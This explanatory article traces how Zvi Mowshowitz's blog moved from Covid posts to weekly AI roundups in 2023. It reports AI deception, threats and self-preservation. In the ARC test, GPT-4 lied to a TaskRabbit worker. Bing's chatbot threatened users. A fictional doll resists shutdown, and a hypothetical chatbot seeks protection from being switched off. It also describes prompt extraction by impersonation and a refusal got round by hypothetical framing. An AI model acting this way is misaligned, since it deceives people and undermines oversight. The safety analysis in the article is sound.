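# How Zvi Mowshowitz's Numbered Weekly AI Posts Began in 2023 and Passed a Hundred Issues

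## What was the blog before it turned to AI?

Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had two main subjects before AI. It began with essays on reasoning. It then turned to the pandemic, and from 17 April 2020 to 23 February 2023 Mowshowitz wrote the Covid series, a weekly post on the disease and the response to it. The blog's main regular feature is now a long weekly roundup of AI news with his commentary. The first issue, "AI #1", appeared in February 2023, and issue 197 came out on 3 December 2026.

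Mowshowitz first became known as a professional player of the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. Magic.gg's Hall of Fame page, *Class of: 2007*, lists four top-eight finishes on the game's Pro Tour, including a win in Tokyo in 2001, and more than ten years of writing about the game. The encyclopedia article *Zvi Mowshowitz* (2026) adds a mathematics degree from Columbia University and a period as co-founder and chief executive of MetaMed, a medical research analysis firm. He had no training in epidemiology or machine learning, and he told readers so. In *AI #1* (2023), he called himself an amateur on AI "the same way I am one everywhere else".

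He also belongs to the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason better, mainly by testing their beliefs against evidence and revising them. Its main online gathering place is LessWrong, a public forum and group blog that grew up around a long set of essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He hoped that people who learned to think well in general would then think well about AI. So AI was a familiar worry in Mowshowitz's circle long before most people had used a chatbot.

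Mowshowitz publishes Don't Worry About the Vase primarily on Substack, a newsletter service that emails each post to subscribers. He also maintains an older WordPress version, and his posts appear on LessWrong under the account name Zvi, where another set of readers comments on them. Everything on the blog is free, and a paid subscription unlocks nothing extra. He often corrects a post after the email has gone out. He attributes this partly to the "speed premium", his term for the added value of quick commentary, and he accepts less checking in order to publish sooner.

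A reader could pick up almost any of the early posts years later without missing much. In 2017 Mowshowitz wrote a sequence on the hidden drawbacks of having choices, with a much-cited essay on "slack", which he defines as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. In December 2019 he wrote what he considers effectively a book about large organisations, drawing on the sociologist Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes*. He also wrote many posts about Magic and computer games, until he noticed that they lost him subscribers.

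### The Covid series

Mowshowitz later said he had not meant to write weekly Covid posts. He had warned friends and coworkers about the virus early in 2020 but kept quiet in public because he felt he had no particular standing to speak about it. On 2 March he changed his mind and published "Coronavirus is Here". More posts followed that spring, including one on R0 (the average number of people each infected person infects) and one on a popular forecasting model, which he called "obvious nonsense" in the title. An online debate with the economist Robin Hanson pushed him to do more.

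One of these early posts was about initial viral load, the amount of virus a person takes in at infection. Mowshowitz thought that a small dose probably led to much milder illness than a large one, but he was highly uncertain and wanted researchers to test the idea by deliberately infecting young, healthy volunteers. The post found readers before Mowshowitz had started a series. The economist Arnold Kling, who was tracking the death figures on his own blog, heard of it from a commenter and quoted it in *Zvi Mowshowitz on viral load* (2020).

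Zvi published the first weekly post on 17 April, "without realizing what I was doing", as he later put it. By 23 April he had a plan. In the second post, *My Covid-19 Thinking*, Zvi (2020) told LessWrong readers that he would try a weekly update "while there are interesting things to say".

That second post is a good example of how he worked. New York State's figures had fallen by half in 22 days. If an infected person takes about five days to infect the next, that is 4.4 rounds of infection, and to halve over that many rounds, the figures must shrink to about 0.85 of their previous size in each. Each case was therefore producing roughly 0.85 new ones, and he put the plausible range at 0.75 to 0.9.

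He then tried to work backwards from deaths to infections. The state had reported 474 deaths on 22 April, which he raised to 717 to allow for deaths that officials had missed. If one infected person in a hundred dies, 23 days after infection, then about 71,700 people caught the virus on 30 March. Extending the curve from there gave him 1.92 million infections to date, but only about 1.04 million of those had happened long enough ago to have caused deaths. Dividing the deaths so far by that smaller number gave a fatality rate of 2 percent, double the rate he had started from. He told readers that the check had failed, changed his assumptions about how fast the epidemic had doubled and how long victims took to die, and ended with an estimate that about 19 percent of the state and roughly 30 percent of New York City had been infected.

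As he was finishing, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced that the state's antibody survey had found rates of 13.85 percent statewide and 21.2 percent in the city. Mowshowitz's estimates were about 40 percent higher. He published them anyway, alongside the survey's numbers, and left the discrepancy to address the following week. His reasoning is easy to follow and to attack, presumably by design. But he had adjusted two assumptions until his calculations worked, so that result was weak evidence that he was right, and the survey was the real test of his estimates.

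Readers also did some of the checking. Mowshowitz had passed on a paper's claim that the European strain of the virus was deadlier than others. A LessWrong commenter who seemed to know laboratory work replied that the researchers had not explained how they measured and diluted their virus cultures, so the differences they found might have come from the batches rather than the strains. Such corrections came after publication, so early readers saw them only if they returned to the post.

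He occasionally departed from his weekly routine to set out his general view. On 31 May 2020 he wrote that people were wrong to sort activities into "safe" and "risky", because the risks follow a power law, with a few activities (indoors, close together, for a long time) vastly more dangerous than the rest. He cautioned that he was only recording these views there, not arguing for them from the evidence.

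### AI in single posts

The blog did not cover AI as regularly. *AI #1* opens with a list of five earlier posts: "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day", "Next Level Seinfeld", "Escape Velocity From Bullshit Jobs", a review of the film *Megan*, and "On AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".

ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program that writes answers by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing and then refine it using human judgments. Because they do not write its answers or its rules for answering by hand, its behaviour can surprise them. "Jailbreaking" means coaxing it into giving answers that they tried to block. By February 2023, the historian behind the blog ACOUP was reporting in *Collections* (2023) that students had handed in assignments written with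 ChatGPT.

Homework is also an example in *Escape Velocity from Bullshit Jobs*, which Mowshowitz wrote before OpenAI released GPT-4. The post starts from the claim that if much of the economy is make-work, automating it achieves nothing, because institutions will invent more. For example, students use ChatGPT to skip pointless assignments, and schools change the conditions until the students are doing pointless work again. Mowshowitz argues that whether new make-work cancels out AI's gains depends on how fast it can grow. Suppose the tax authority demands 100 pages of paperwork per employee, which takes ten hours, and GPT-4 cuts that to one hour. Officials might eventually demand 500 pages and take up all ten hours again. But he guesses that inventing another 400 pages would take them at least a decade, and GPT-5 would be out long before then. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution,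 when production outgrew population for long enough to break the old link between more people and more poverty.

He allows for exceptions. Where only relative standing counts, as in admission to Harvard, better tools help everyone and change little, and institutions can always demand more hours of physical attendance, which no chatbot can supply. Mowshowitz thought AI would outpace make-work if it improved as fast as its advocates expected, but he was "deeply skeptical" that it would improve that fast. He has since changed his view of the pace. In 2026 he wrote that he longed for the relaxing, boring speed of events in 2023.

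The post on Yudkowsky is about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the threat comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or beat people at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky called the text a poorly organised list of rants, and in *On AGI Ruin* (2022) Mowshowitz rebuilt it as an argument in ten points. In his version, a powerful AGI that its builders have failed to make safe kills everyone quickly, so they get no second attempt. Safety methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones, nobody properly understands what goes on inside these systems, and most safety research is useless. Mowshowitz adds a point that he thinks follows from the rest, that attempts at safety research have mostly made AI more capable. People could probably still solve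 the problem with a century and unlimited retries, but they will not have that long. Within two years of the first group being able to build a powerful AGI, five more will be able to, and the only known ways of stopping them require a powerful AGI.

Mowshowitz accepted most of this, in several places with the words "Yes, obviously." He was least convinced by the two-year window, which assumes that no secret insight or difference in skill could give one group a long lead. He saw no reason to be confident of that. He pointed out that many discoveries went unmade for years although someone could have made them at any time, and that people have sometimes ignored an innovation even when its inventor tried to tell everyone about it. He also doubted that people who stole a leading group's code would be competent enough to use it. His doubt about the window matters because the whole argument depends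 on time being short. But he thought that even with more time there would still be no plan for using it, and he judged the probability of doom "highly unacceptable" even if all his hopeful doubts proved right.

He warned at the start of the post that he did not work in AI safety, lacked technical knowledge and would be wrong in many ways. He had not planned to write it, but anonymous sponsors paid for his time and persuaded him that people wanted it.

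The film review covers some of the same ground for readers who would never read Yudkowsky's list. *Megan* is a horror film about a robot doll whose maker tells it to protect a girl, Cady, from physical and emotional harm. The doll resists being switched off, since it cannot protect anyone while it is off, and it starts killing. Mowshowitz argues that the film shows people failing at an unrealistically easy version of the problem. The doll reveals its hostility early, while its maker could still act, and no rival company is racing to build another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested that the doll could have followed something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which rank a robot's duties. Mowshowitz replies that ranking does not help. If protecting Cady comes first and obeying the maker second, the doll may refuse any order that affects Cady's safety, which includes nearly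 every order.

In these posts Mowshowitz is alarmed about where AI might end up but doubts that it is getting there quickly. Occasional essays were enough to express both views, which may be why he had no weekly AI post, though he never gave that as his reason.

### A boring week

By early 2023 the Covid series had a fixed form. The post of 16 February 2023 follows it, with opening remarks, an executive summary, the week's numbers, and then comments on news and research under separate headings. The numbers section first compares the previous week's forecast with the results. Mowshowitz had predicted 220,000 American cases and 2,750 deaths, falls of 7 and 10 percent. The actual figures were 225,000 and 2,823, falls of 5 and 8 percent.

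He was within 3 percent on both counts, but it was not a hard week to forecast. Going by his percentages, the previous week had about 237,000 cases and 3,060 deaths, and someone who repeated those figures would have missed by about 5 percent on cases and 8 percent on deaths. Still, the routine put his misses in front of readers every week, next to his opinions.

The commentary was much rougher. He attacked a study of Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for Covid, because most of the gap between treated and untreated patients appeared on day zero, while patients by default got the drug on day one. The drug could hardly have caused a difference that appeared before patients took it. The objection is sound if his facts were right, but he took them from other people's criticisms and decided he didn't need to go through the paper itself. He still thought Paxlovid was an excellent drug that doctors should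 use more. He also saw a rise in heart attacks over the first two years of the pandemic as a sign that the official count of Covid deaths was modestly too low.

Much of the rest had nothing to do with Covid. Mowshowitz wrote about abortion pills, womb transplants, the growing size of American meals, and the YouTube star MrBeast, whom he defended against critics of a video about paying for operations to cure blindness. The Covid items were largely about things ending. Johns Hopkins University was closing its case tracker, New York had dropped its mask rule for health care facilities, and the World Health Organization had abandoned plans to investigate where the virus came from.

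He forecast 210,000 Covid cases and 2,625 deaths for the next week, and saw no reason to expect anything but a slow, steady decline. In April 2020 he had promised to continue as long as there were interesting things to say. Now he called Covid boring, "which is great", and his open browser tabs were all about the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

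## Why did he start a weekly AI post in February 2023?

Two weeks earlier, on 2 February 2023, Mowshowitz had asked whether weekly Covid posts still made sense. The American government had just set 11 May as the end of its official Covid emergency. He had planned to stop when the content ran out, but "somehow I still end up with a bunch of content every week". He was no longer sure that it was the right content or that a weekly post was the right form for it, and he told readers he had not decided.

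On 7 February, Microsoft launched a new version of Bing with a chatbot that could search the web and answer in full sentences (Microsoft, 2023). It was a preview with a waiting list. Users who got in soon posted screenshots of the chatbot insulting and threatening them.

By 16 February Mowshowitz was calling the chatbot "rather unhinged". He hoped the episode would make companies hesitate before connecting such systems to the internet, but said he was not holding his breath. He had also "half-joked" that he would have to switch to weekly AI posts. He said everyone who replied took the joke seriously and liked the idea. On 21 February he published *AI #1*, which he introduced as an attempt at a roundup of Sydney (Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot) and the week's other AI events.

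The Covid series ended on 23 February, two days after the AI series began. In the last post, Mowshowitz recalled a judge at Magic tournaments who used to tell players that the best possible situation was an opponent who didn't show up. He had likewise hoped every week for a Covid update with nothing in it, and now he could stop. He wrote that he had to turn to other things, starting with "the possibility of AI destroying all value in the universe", though it was not the topic he would have picked first.

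He would no longer look for Covid news or check his list of Covid accounts on Twitter, though he would keep what he came across and might still write an occasional post. He also stopped making formal forecasts. His last one, from the week before, was exactly right on cases and about 10 percent too high on deaths. The cases matched partly because he had cut Arizona's reported count from 23,000, which he took for a backlog, to 4,000. He had also forgotten to allow for a public holiday.

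### What Sydney did

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posed as an OpenAI developer and asked the chatbot to print its instructions. It produced a long list of rules, including one against disclosing the name Sydney. In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought the list was probably genuine, since several people had extracted nearly the same text by different methods.

Von Hagen then asked the chatbot what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. It searched the web for his name and found that he had tweeted about the rules. Its answer called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and continued, "My rules are more important than not harming you". It said it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, but would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Although von Hagen's question had prompted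 the comparison between rules and harm, the chatbot had looked up a real person and threatened him. Mowshowitz thought this case "could be said to have started it all".

The argument about the year began when a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot answered that the film would not come out until December 2022, though it correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that December 2022 had already passed, the chatbot kept its answer about the film and insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. As the user persisted, it wrote "You have not been a good user" and asked for an apology, with a button for admitting the mistake.

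Kevin Roose of the New York Times asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, and then what destructive acts might satisfy it. It began a list that included hacking and spreading propaganda, but a refusal then replaced the message. Roose got the list back by asking hypothetically. Later he asked for a secret, and the chatbot declared that it loved him. When he replied that he was married, it told him that he was not happy with his wife. In a passage that appeared in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), Roose concluded that his main worry about these models was no longer factual errors, but that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things.

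Mowshowitz was less impressed. He thought the list of destructive acts was a good answer to Roose's question, and that Roose had drawn the chatbot out the way reporters draw out people. When Roose asked for the names of junior employees on the project, the chatbot gave him Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee. Computer scientists use the names Alice, Bob and Carol in made-up examples, so at least that part of the confession was almost certainly fiction, which supports Mowshowitz's view.

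In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, Bing's chatbot became hostile about news coverage of it. It denied its reported mistakes and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. It then compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a 1990s murder, and said the reporter had an ugly face and bad teeth. Microsoft declined further comment. *Sunday, 19th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes the agency's Matt O'Brien, who wrote that Bing itself had "agreed to comment" and had asked the agency not to "cherry-pick the negative examples".

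Mowshowitz had not used the chatbot when he wrote about it. He worked from press reports, other people's screenshots and a collection of examples by a LessWrong user called Evhub. Screenshots are easy to fake, but Willison decided these were probably real because they resembled one another so closely. The New York Times printed its whole transcript, which makes it the best evidence of the four. But people shared the conversations that went wrong, so the examples show what the chatbot could do but not how often it did it.

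### Microsoft's limits

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns, each a question and a reply, and limited each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the model, and that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns. Microsoft also added filters that cut the chatbot off when users asked about its opinions or feelings.

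*Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023) includes a fuller explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing. If a user writes rude or strange things for many turns, the model can lose track of who wrote what and start predicting the user's next message instead of replying. Shorter conversations make this less likely. Parakhin said the company had missed this form of attack at first.

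His explanation fits the long quarrels better than von Hagen's case, where the threats came in reply to a single question, apparently the first of the conversation. A limit of five turns would not have prevented them. Willison found that a user had already reported a very similar conversation on a public support forum on 23 November 2022, when Microsoft was quietly testing the chatbot in India and elsewhere. He guessed that nobody passed the report on to the people in charge because it was so hard to understand.

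Mowshowitz thought the five-turn limit would prevent the strangest conversations but also get in the way of real research. He was less bothered by the ban on Bing talking about itself, which took away some fun but should not affect "mundane utility", his term for the everyday usefulness of AI systems. Microsoft soon loosened the limits, first to 6 turns per session and 60 chats a day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*), and by 1 June to 30 turns and 300 chats (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

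### Sydney and GPT-4

Mowshowitz had already published three issues by 14 March, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, the most famous AI release of that spring. GPT-4 therefore didn't start the series, but it gave Mowshowitz plenty to write about from then on.

In February, though, the writer Gwern Branwen, who follows AI closely, had guessed in a LessWrong comment that Sydney was itself a GPT-4 model. Gwern wanted to explain why it behaved so differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people rate highly. RLHF takes a lot of data and is difficult to get right. Microsoft had released its chatbot only about two and a half months after ChatGPT came out, and Gwern thought OpenAI would not have shared its ratings or methods with a partner that was also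 a rival. Gwern concluded that Microsoft had probably taken a raw GPT-4 model and trained it quickly on sample conversations.

A model with that training would imitate all sorts of people on the internet, so it would be polite in a polite conversation and quarrelsome in a quarrel. Gwern added that the chatbot could search the web and find articles about its own worst moments, which would then become part of the text it was continuing. As people wrote more about Sydney, the chatbot would have more material for playing that character.

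The schedule was the weak point in Gwern's argument. He acknowledged that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described seeing the model the previous summer, which could extend the two and a half months to about six, but he thought even six months was short for the job. The leaked rules had looked to Willison like an attempt to control the chatbot with written instructions, so he had separately suspected that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. Mowshowitz quoted Gwern's comment at length in *AI #1* and considered it the most likely explanation.

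On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that Bing had been running on it. In a post that GeekWire quoted, he wrote that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the last five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". The preview had launched five weeks earlier, on 7 February.

Gwern took the whole hypothesis as confirmed, but Mehdi's statement confirms only that the model was GPT-4. The evidence that Microsoft skipped RLHF is indirect and inconclusive. Gwern pointed to a long talk by Microsoft's Sarah Bird on how the company had trained the chatbot, in which she did not seem to mention RLHF, and to a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it without more training. GPT-4 helped start the series as the unnamed model inside Bing, three weeks before OpenAI announced it.

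### Weighing the reasons

Covid had been fading for a long time, and the case and death counts don't explain why Mowshowitz stopped in that particular week. Between his posts of 2 and 23 February, weekly American cases fell from 229,000 to 210,000 and deaths from 3,437 to 2,396, but he had expected a decline and found it dull. By his own account, he still had material every week but no longer believed the posts helped anyone much. That was a good reason to end a series on Covid, but not to start one on AI. On 23 February he wrote that he would have much preferred to explore very different parts of the world.

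The Bing episode explains the timing far better. Mowshowitz opened *AI #1* by saying he was writing it because of the number of Bing tabs open in his browser, and noted that people who had never been alarmed about AI were now "freaking out". He had written about ChatGPT within days of its release without starting a series. Sydney may have been different because many users were reporting new incidents every day while Microsoft changed the product in response. He had already spent three years turning that sort of news into a weekly post.

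The threats worried Mowshowitz less than the fact that Microsoft had released something so plainly unready and that Nadella had said he was "most excited about starting a new race". He wrote that it would not bother him much if a search engine sometimes "develops an attitude", since the user could restart the chat, and he warned readers not to take a model's statements about its feelings too seriously.

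The only evidence that readers influenced him is his remark of 16 February about the replies to his joke. People who reply to a writer they already follow are likely to want more from him, so the replies were a poor measure of demand. They may still have swayed him while he was undecided, as anonymous sponsors had when they persuaded him to write about Yudkowsky's list. But he had the idea before anyone encouraged it, and he didn't mention readers when he gave his reasons a week later. *AI #1* was already out when one reader of the last Covid post asked him to keep up some kind of weekly post, and another replied that his talents would be better used elsewhere.

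The remaining reason is his belief that AI might kill everyone, the only reason he gave on 23 February for turning to AI. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview recorded on 1 February 2024 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he traced this belief to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. They debated "foom", the idea that an AI above a certain level could rapidly make itself far more capable, and he thought Yudkowsky was obviously right on the main point. Since then, almost all his charitable donations had gone to Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, and to groups like the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better.

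He had held this belief for well over a decade without writing a weekly post about it, so it cannot by itself explain why he started in February 2023. It does explain why, with Covid nearly over, he chose a subject he did not want. In a footnote on 16 February he joked that "we are definitely all going to die", but that this was now somewhat clearer, so maybe some people would try to prevent it. The joke suggests that because of Bing he could now expect other people to listen, though he had no new reason to think AI dangerous. He wrote *AI #1* for readers who did not know LessWrong or its ideas.

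### His account a year later

In the 2024 interview, Mowshowitz said that he had been following AI full time for about a year. He had tracked it "somewhat" before he "transitioned away from COVID and towards AI instead". This matches what he wrote at the time, but makes the change sound more deliberate than it was. Three weeks before the last Covid post, he had not decided whether to stop, and a week before it, he was still half joking about a weekly AI post. His short answer also left out Bing, which was the first thing he mentioned in *AI #1*.

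He did explain why he had not tried to do more about AI earlier. He had thought himself too weak in mathematics and machine learning to help, and only "over the last year" had he found that he could. He learned this by writing the posts, so it cannot have been his reason for starting them. His memory of the beginning is closer to "Not my desired first pick". He recalled thinking, "Oh god, am I going to do this?", and expecting it to be bad for his state of mind.

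## What did the first five issues contain?

Mowshowitz opened *AI #1* by listing what he would leave out: most news more than a week old, almost everything technical, guesses about how AGI might arrive, and most proposals for making AI safe. He told readers to jump to whatever interested them and urged them not to focus on the conclusion. He also warned that he was not the best source for anyone who wanted depth, and that he would sometimes state a belief without defending it, which leaves a newcomer to take several of his main claims on trust.

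A long list of Sydney's threats and declarations of love comes first, followed by Gwern's explanation. Partway through Gwern's comment, Mowshowitz quoted the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who thought that most of the examples were not really misalignment, meaning an AI acting against its makers' intentions. Wentworth argued that a model that writes "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" has produced a plausible sentence and may not be planning anything, but that text that actually drove someone to suicide would be different. Mowshowitz likewise distinguished between a model expressing a dangerous goal and pursuing one.

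Mowshowitz described how a chatbot like Sydney could do great harm without wanting anything. In his scenario, it becomes the main way people search, and it learns from the internet to be nice to those who are nice to it. People who praise it in public get friendlier search results and more visitors to their websites. Businesses start flattering it, critics go quiet, and supporting it becomes a social movement. The chatbot then predicts that a chatbot in its position would ask for more computing power and a rule against shutting it down, and its supporters demand both. Mowshowitz thought this very unlikely, but he quoted someone who was already nervous about criticising Bing in public.

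### The race

Gwern had guessed that Microsoft's chief executive set a hard deadline so that the chatbot would come out before Google's. Mowshowitz called this "the core story" and argued from it that the more groups race to build AI, the less time each has to make it safe, and the more likely one of them is to make a fatal mistake. He said companies were already cutting corners to win search customers, and the stakes would be far higher with AGI.

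But Gwern was inferring the deadline from outside the company, and haste may not be the whole explanation. In *AI #2*, on 2 March, Mowshowitz passed on a report that Microsoft had tested some form of Sydney for a year. If it had that long, its failure to act on the November forum complaint suggests carelessness too.

Mowshowitz hoped that investors would punish companies for such releases. Microsoft's shares fell from $272 on 14 February to $258 three days later, about 5 percent, but they were still up 11 percent for the month. Google's shares had dropped about 10 percent after a demonstration of its own chatbot that, by his account, contained fewer errors than Microsoft's. Mowshowitz, who owned both stocks, concluded that the market was bad at pricing AI, which would also make it a poor way to make companies careful.

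He put most of the blame on Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI because he did not trust Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, to build AGI alone. Mowshowitz compared this to monkeys competing for a poisoned banana that will kill them all no matter which one gets it first. Musk had also wanted OpenAI to share its work openly, which would have let still more rivals join.

A Bloomberg article that Mowshowitz quoted gave this some support. It reported that Microsoft's challenge had forced Google to release technology it would normally have kept back. But that does not show that Google would have stayed alone without Musk. If Yudkowsky was right about the two-year window, one additional company hardly matters, so the case against Musk depends on Mowshowitz's doubts about the window.

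In the second issue, Musk was recruiting researchers to build a rival to ChatGPT, which he considered too "woke", and Mowshowitz begged him not to do "the worst possible thing" a second time. *AI #5*, on 30 March, covered a report by the news site Semafor that Musk had tried to take over OpenAI in 2018. According to the report, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, refused, and Musk left and withheld most of a promised billion dollars. OpenAI then began seeking profits and turned to Microsoft.

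### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

The investor Balaji Srinivasan expected many AGIs, each limiting what the others could do. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #1* that the first to appear would have an insurmountable head start. Even without one, he saw no reason to expect AGIs to be as close in ability as people are. He also expected them to collude, but his only support for this was a reference to game theory and decision theory. If they did limit one another, he argued, humans would still have no say, and the AGIs would use much of the universe's resources on an arms race.

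The last reply is the hardest to answer, because even if Srinivasan is right about a balance of power, it might not help people. The claim about a head start depends on how quickly an AI could improve itself, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had been disputing since 2008.

Hanson had a more developed case for competition. He compares AGI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which had many components and led to strong competition because coordination is hard. He expects AGI to do the same, with enough respect for existing rights that ordinary humans will be fine. In *AI #3*, on 9 March, Mowshowitz called this an excellent statement of Hanson's position but did not answer it there.

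### What Is To Be Done?

In the first issue's closing section, Mowshowitz could not name a company to work for, a charity to support or a policy to back, and he expected regulation to miss the real problem. His main advice was to avoid work that makes AI more capable and to talk other people out of it.

The reasoning comes earlier in the post, in a list of basics. An AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, an idea called the orthogonality thesis. Whatever its goal, a sufficiently capable AI that plans ahead will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources and power. The rest follows Yudkowsky's argument that people get only one attempt at making such a system safe, so faster progress leaves less time to learn how. Mowshowitz thought most people who joined AI companies to make them safer were fooling themselves and speeding up AI progress.

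He did approve of studying how existing models work. He also wanted cheaper housing and more hope for the future, because he thought people who are less desperate think better and make better choices. He conceded that the less time remains, the less these efforts help. He told anyone considering violence not to use it.

Mowshowitz tried to follow his own advice about capabilities. Researchers had found mistakes in 7 of Bing's 15 answers about major news stories, and he thought he knew how to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. He kept the idea to himself because publishing it would speed up AI if he was right and would be useless if he was wrong. A week later he asked publicly whether anyone had tried rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" and severely punishing it for hallucinating.

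A LessWrong reader objected that delaying AI would also cause deaths. An AI that people could control might cure ageing, so by this reader's figures each year of delay would kill 1.6 percent of humanity. The real death rate is about half that, but the reader said the argument held anyway. Another reader replied that delay is a terrible idea if people are unlikely to lose control of AI, but right if the risk is high enough.

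### Complaints about the arguments

One Substack reader liked the post but doubted that it could persuade ordinary people. The reader compared Mowshowitz's Covid writing with that of Katelyn Jetelina, author of *Your Local Epidemiologist*, and said she changed minds, often giving up detail and precision to be readable. The reader thought people worried about the price of eggs would find an AI takeover "nuts", and could not share these essays with friends without losing credibility. Mowshowitz had said he wanted newcomers to follow the post, so the criticism applied to one of his own goals. He explained some terms well, but he also wrote that safe AIs were a "space of measure zero", a phrase most people wouldn't understand.

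Another Substack reader, who thought he was too hopeful, compared making AI safe to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But his proof does not rule out proving things about a particular program, so it does not make a safe AI impossible.

Much of the first issue covered what Mowshowitz called bad takes on "NotKillEveryoneism", his word for preventing human extinction. He thought "AI safety" had come to mean stopping chatbots from saying racist things. One of these takes came from Perry Metzger, who criticized safety researchers for working for years without visible progress and said they should have built AI themselves. Mowshowitz answered that some hard problems can't be broken into steps that show progress, and that the steps available in this case had made AI more dangerous.

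In March Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that people had exaggerated the alignment problem and underestimated their ability to solve it. He added that people who worry about existential risk had called him stupid more often than anyone else had. He was not writing about Mowshowitz in particular and gave no reasons for his optimism. Mowshowitz's regular section on bad takes probably did not improve relations between LeCun and people worried about existential risk.

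Hanson's more specific complaint was that the first issue made the debate look like one between reasonable people who were worried and unworried people with bad arguments. In the second issue Mowshowitz called the complaint very reasonable. He wrote that there were good arguments for expecting things to go well, such as those of the researcher Paul Christiano, but that they still left enough danger to make AI the most important problem in the world. He would have been relieved to hear that the chance of AI destroying everything, if people built it, was only 50 percent.

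Mowshowitz said he would gladly run a section for good sceptical arguments, but nobody was sharing any. The next issue included the section, and by the fifth he was calling it "a happily expanding section".

The best exchange in that section was with Scott Aaronson, who put the risk at about 2 percent. Mowshowitz agreed that AI development should go ahead if the risk was that low, so their disagreement was about the probability. Aaronson believed that knowledge tends to make people morally better, and he noted that few of the best academics had become Nazis. He therefore could not fully accept the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent. Mowshowitz replied that there have been many brilliant villains, and that the thesis is only that an intelligent agent with terrible goals can exist. Even if Aaronson was right, Mowshowitz would still put the risk at perhaps 25 percent. Both numbers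 are personal judgments, and neither man showed how he got from his reasons to his number.

Hanson still had some grounds for complaint. In the same issue, Mowshowitz numbered nearly thirty bad takes so that he could refer to them later without repeating himself. One is that the orthogonality thesis is false and morality will make everything work out, which is close to the view he had just treated as reasonable when Aaronson held it.

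### From Sydney to the weekly news

The second issue has an executive summary that gives a section number for each big story. The stories include a 90 percent price cut for software developers using ChatGPT and a statement in which OpenAI promised to become more cautious as it approached AGI. Mowshowitz thought the statement was better than he had expected, but he did not think OpenAI's safety plans would work. He put near-term developments first, long-term dangers in the middle, and other news and jokes at the end.

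In the third issue, Mowshowitz wrote that the overall structure was "getting settled". The big news was that Meta had given researchers its language model LLaMA and somebody had put it on a public file-sharing network within a day. Within two weeks, Stanford researchers had trained LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for about $100. On one test, the resulting model followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model.

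Mowshowitz thought the most important item that week was the "Waluigi effect", named after a Nintendo villain who is the hero Luigi's opposite. On this theory, a language model infers what kind of character is speaking and continues the text to match. A description of a helpful assistant also nearly describes its opposite, since the same traits are just reversed, and stories are full of villains who pretend to be good. Because a villain can behave well for pages before a single cruel line reveals him, the model switches easily to the villain's part and rarely switches back.

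Mowshowitz considered this by far the best explanation of Sydney's hostility, although two weeks earlier he had favoured Gwern's. The theories overlap, but according to the new one RLHF only teaches the villain to hide better. ChatGPT had gone through RLHF and was much calmer than Sydney, which fits Gwern's account better. Only 25 percent of the followers Mowshowitz polled agreed with the underlying idea that models simulate whatever produces the text.

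He also covered AI's ordinary uses. The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had given writing tasks to 444 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT, which made their work faster and better. But two weeks later only a third of that group were using it in their jobs, and Mowshowitz suspected that the tasks had suited it unusually well. Elsewhere he proposed that magazines swamped with AI-written stories should take a $20 deposit from unknown writers. A Substack reader pointed out that writers had taught beginners for a generation to avoid any publisher who asks for money.

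### GPT-4

*AI #4*, published on 21 March, a week after GPT-4's release, had five sections on OpenAI's announcement and the accompanying safety paper. Mowshowitz noticed that RLHF had damaged the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its accuracy. GPT-4 was very well calibrated before RLHF but afterwards made calibration errors like a person's. He suggested using the earlier version's estimates to colour each claim by how much a reader should trust it.

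OpenAI had also let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should make up an excuse and claimed to have a vision impairment.

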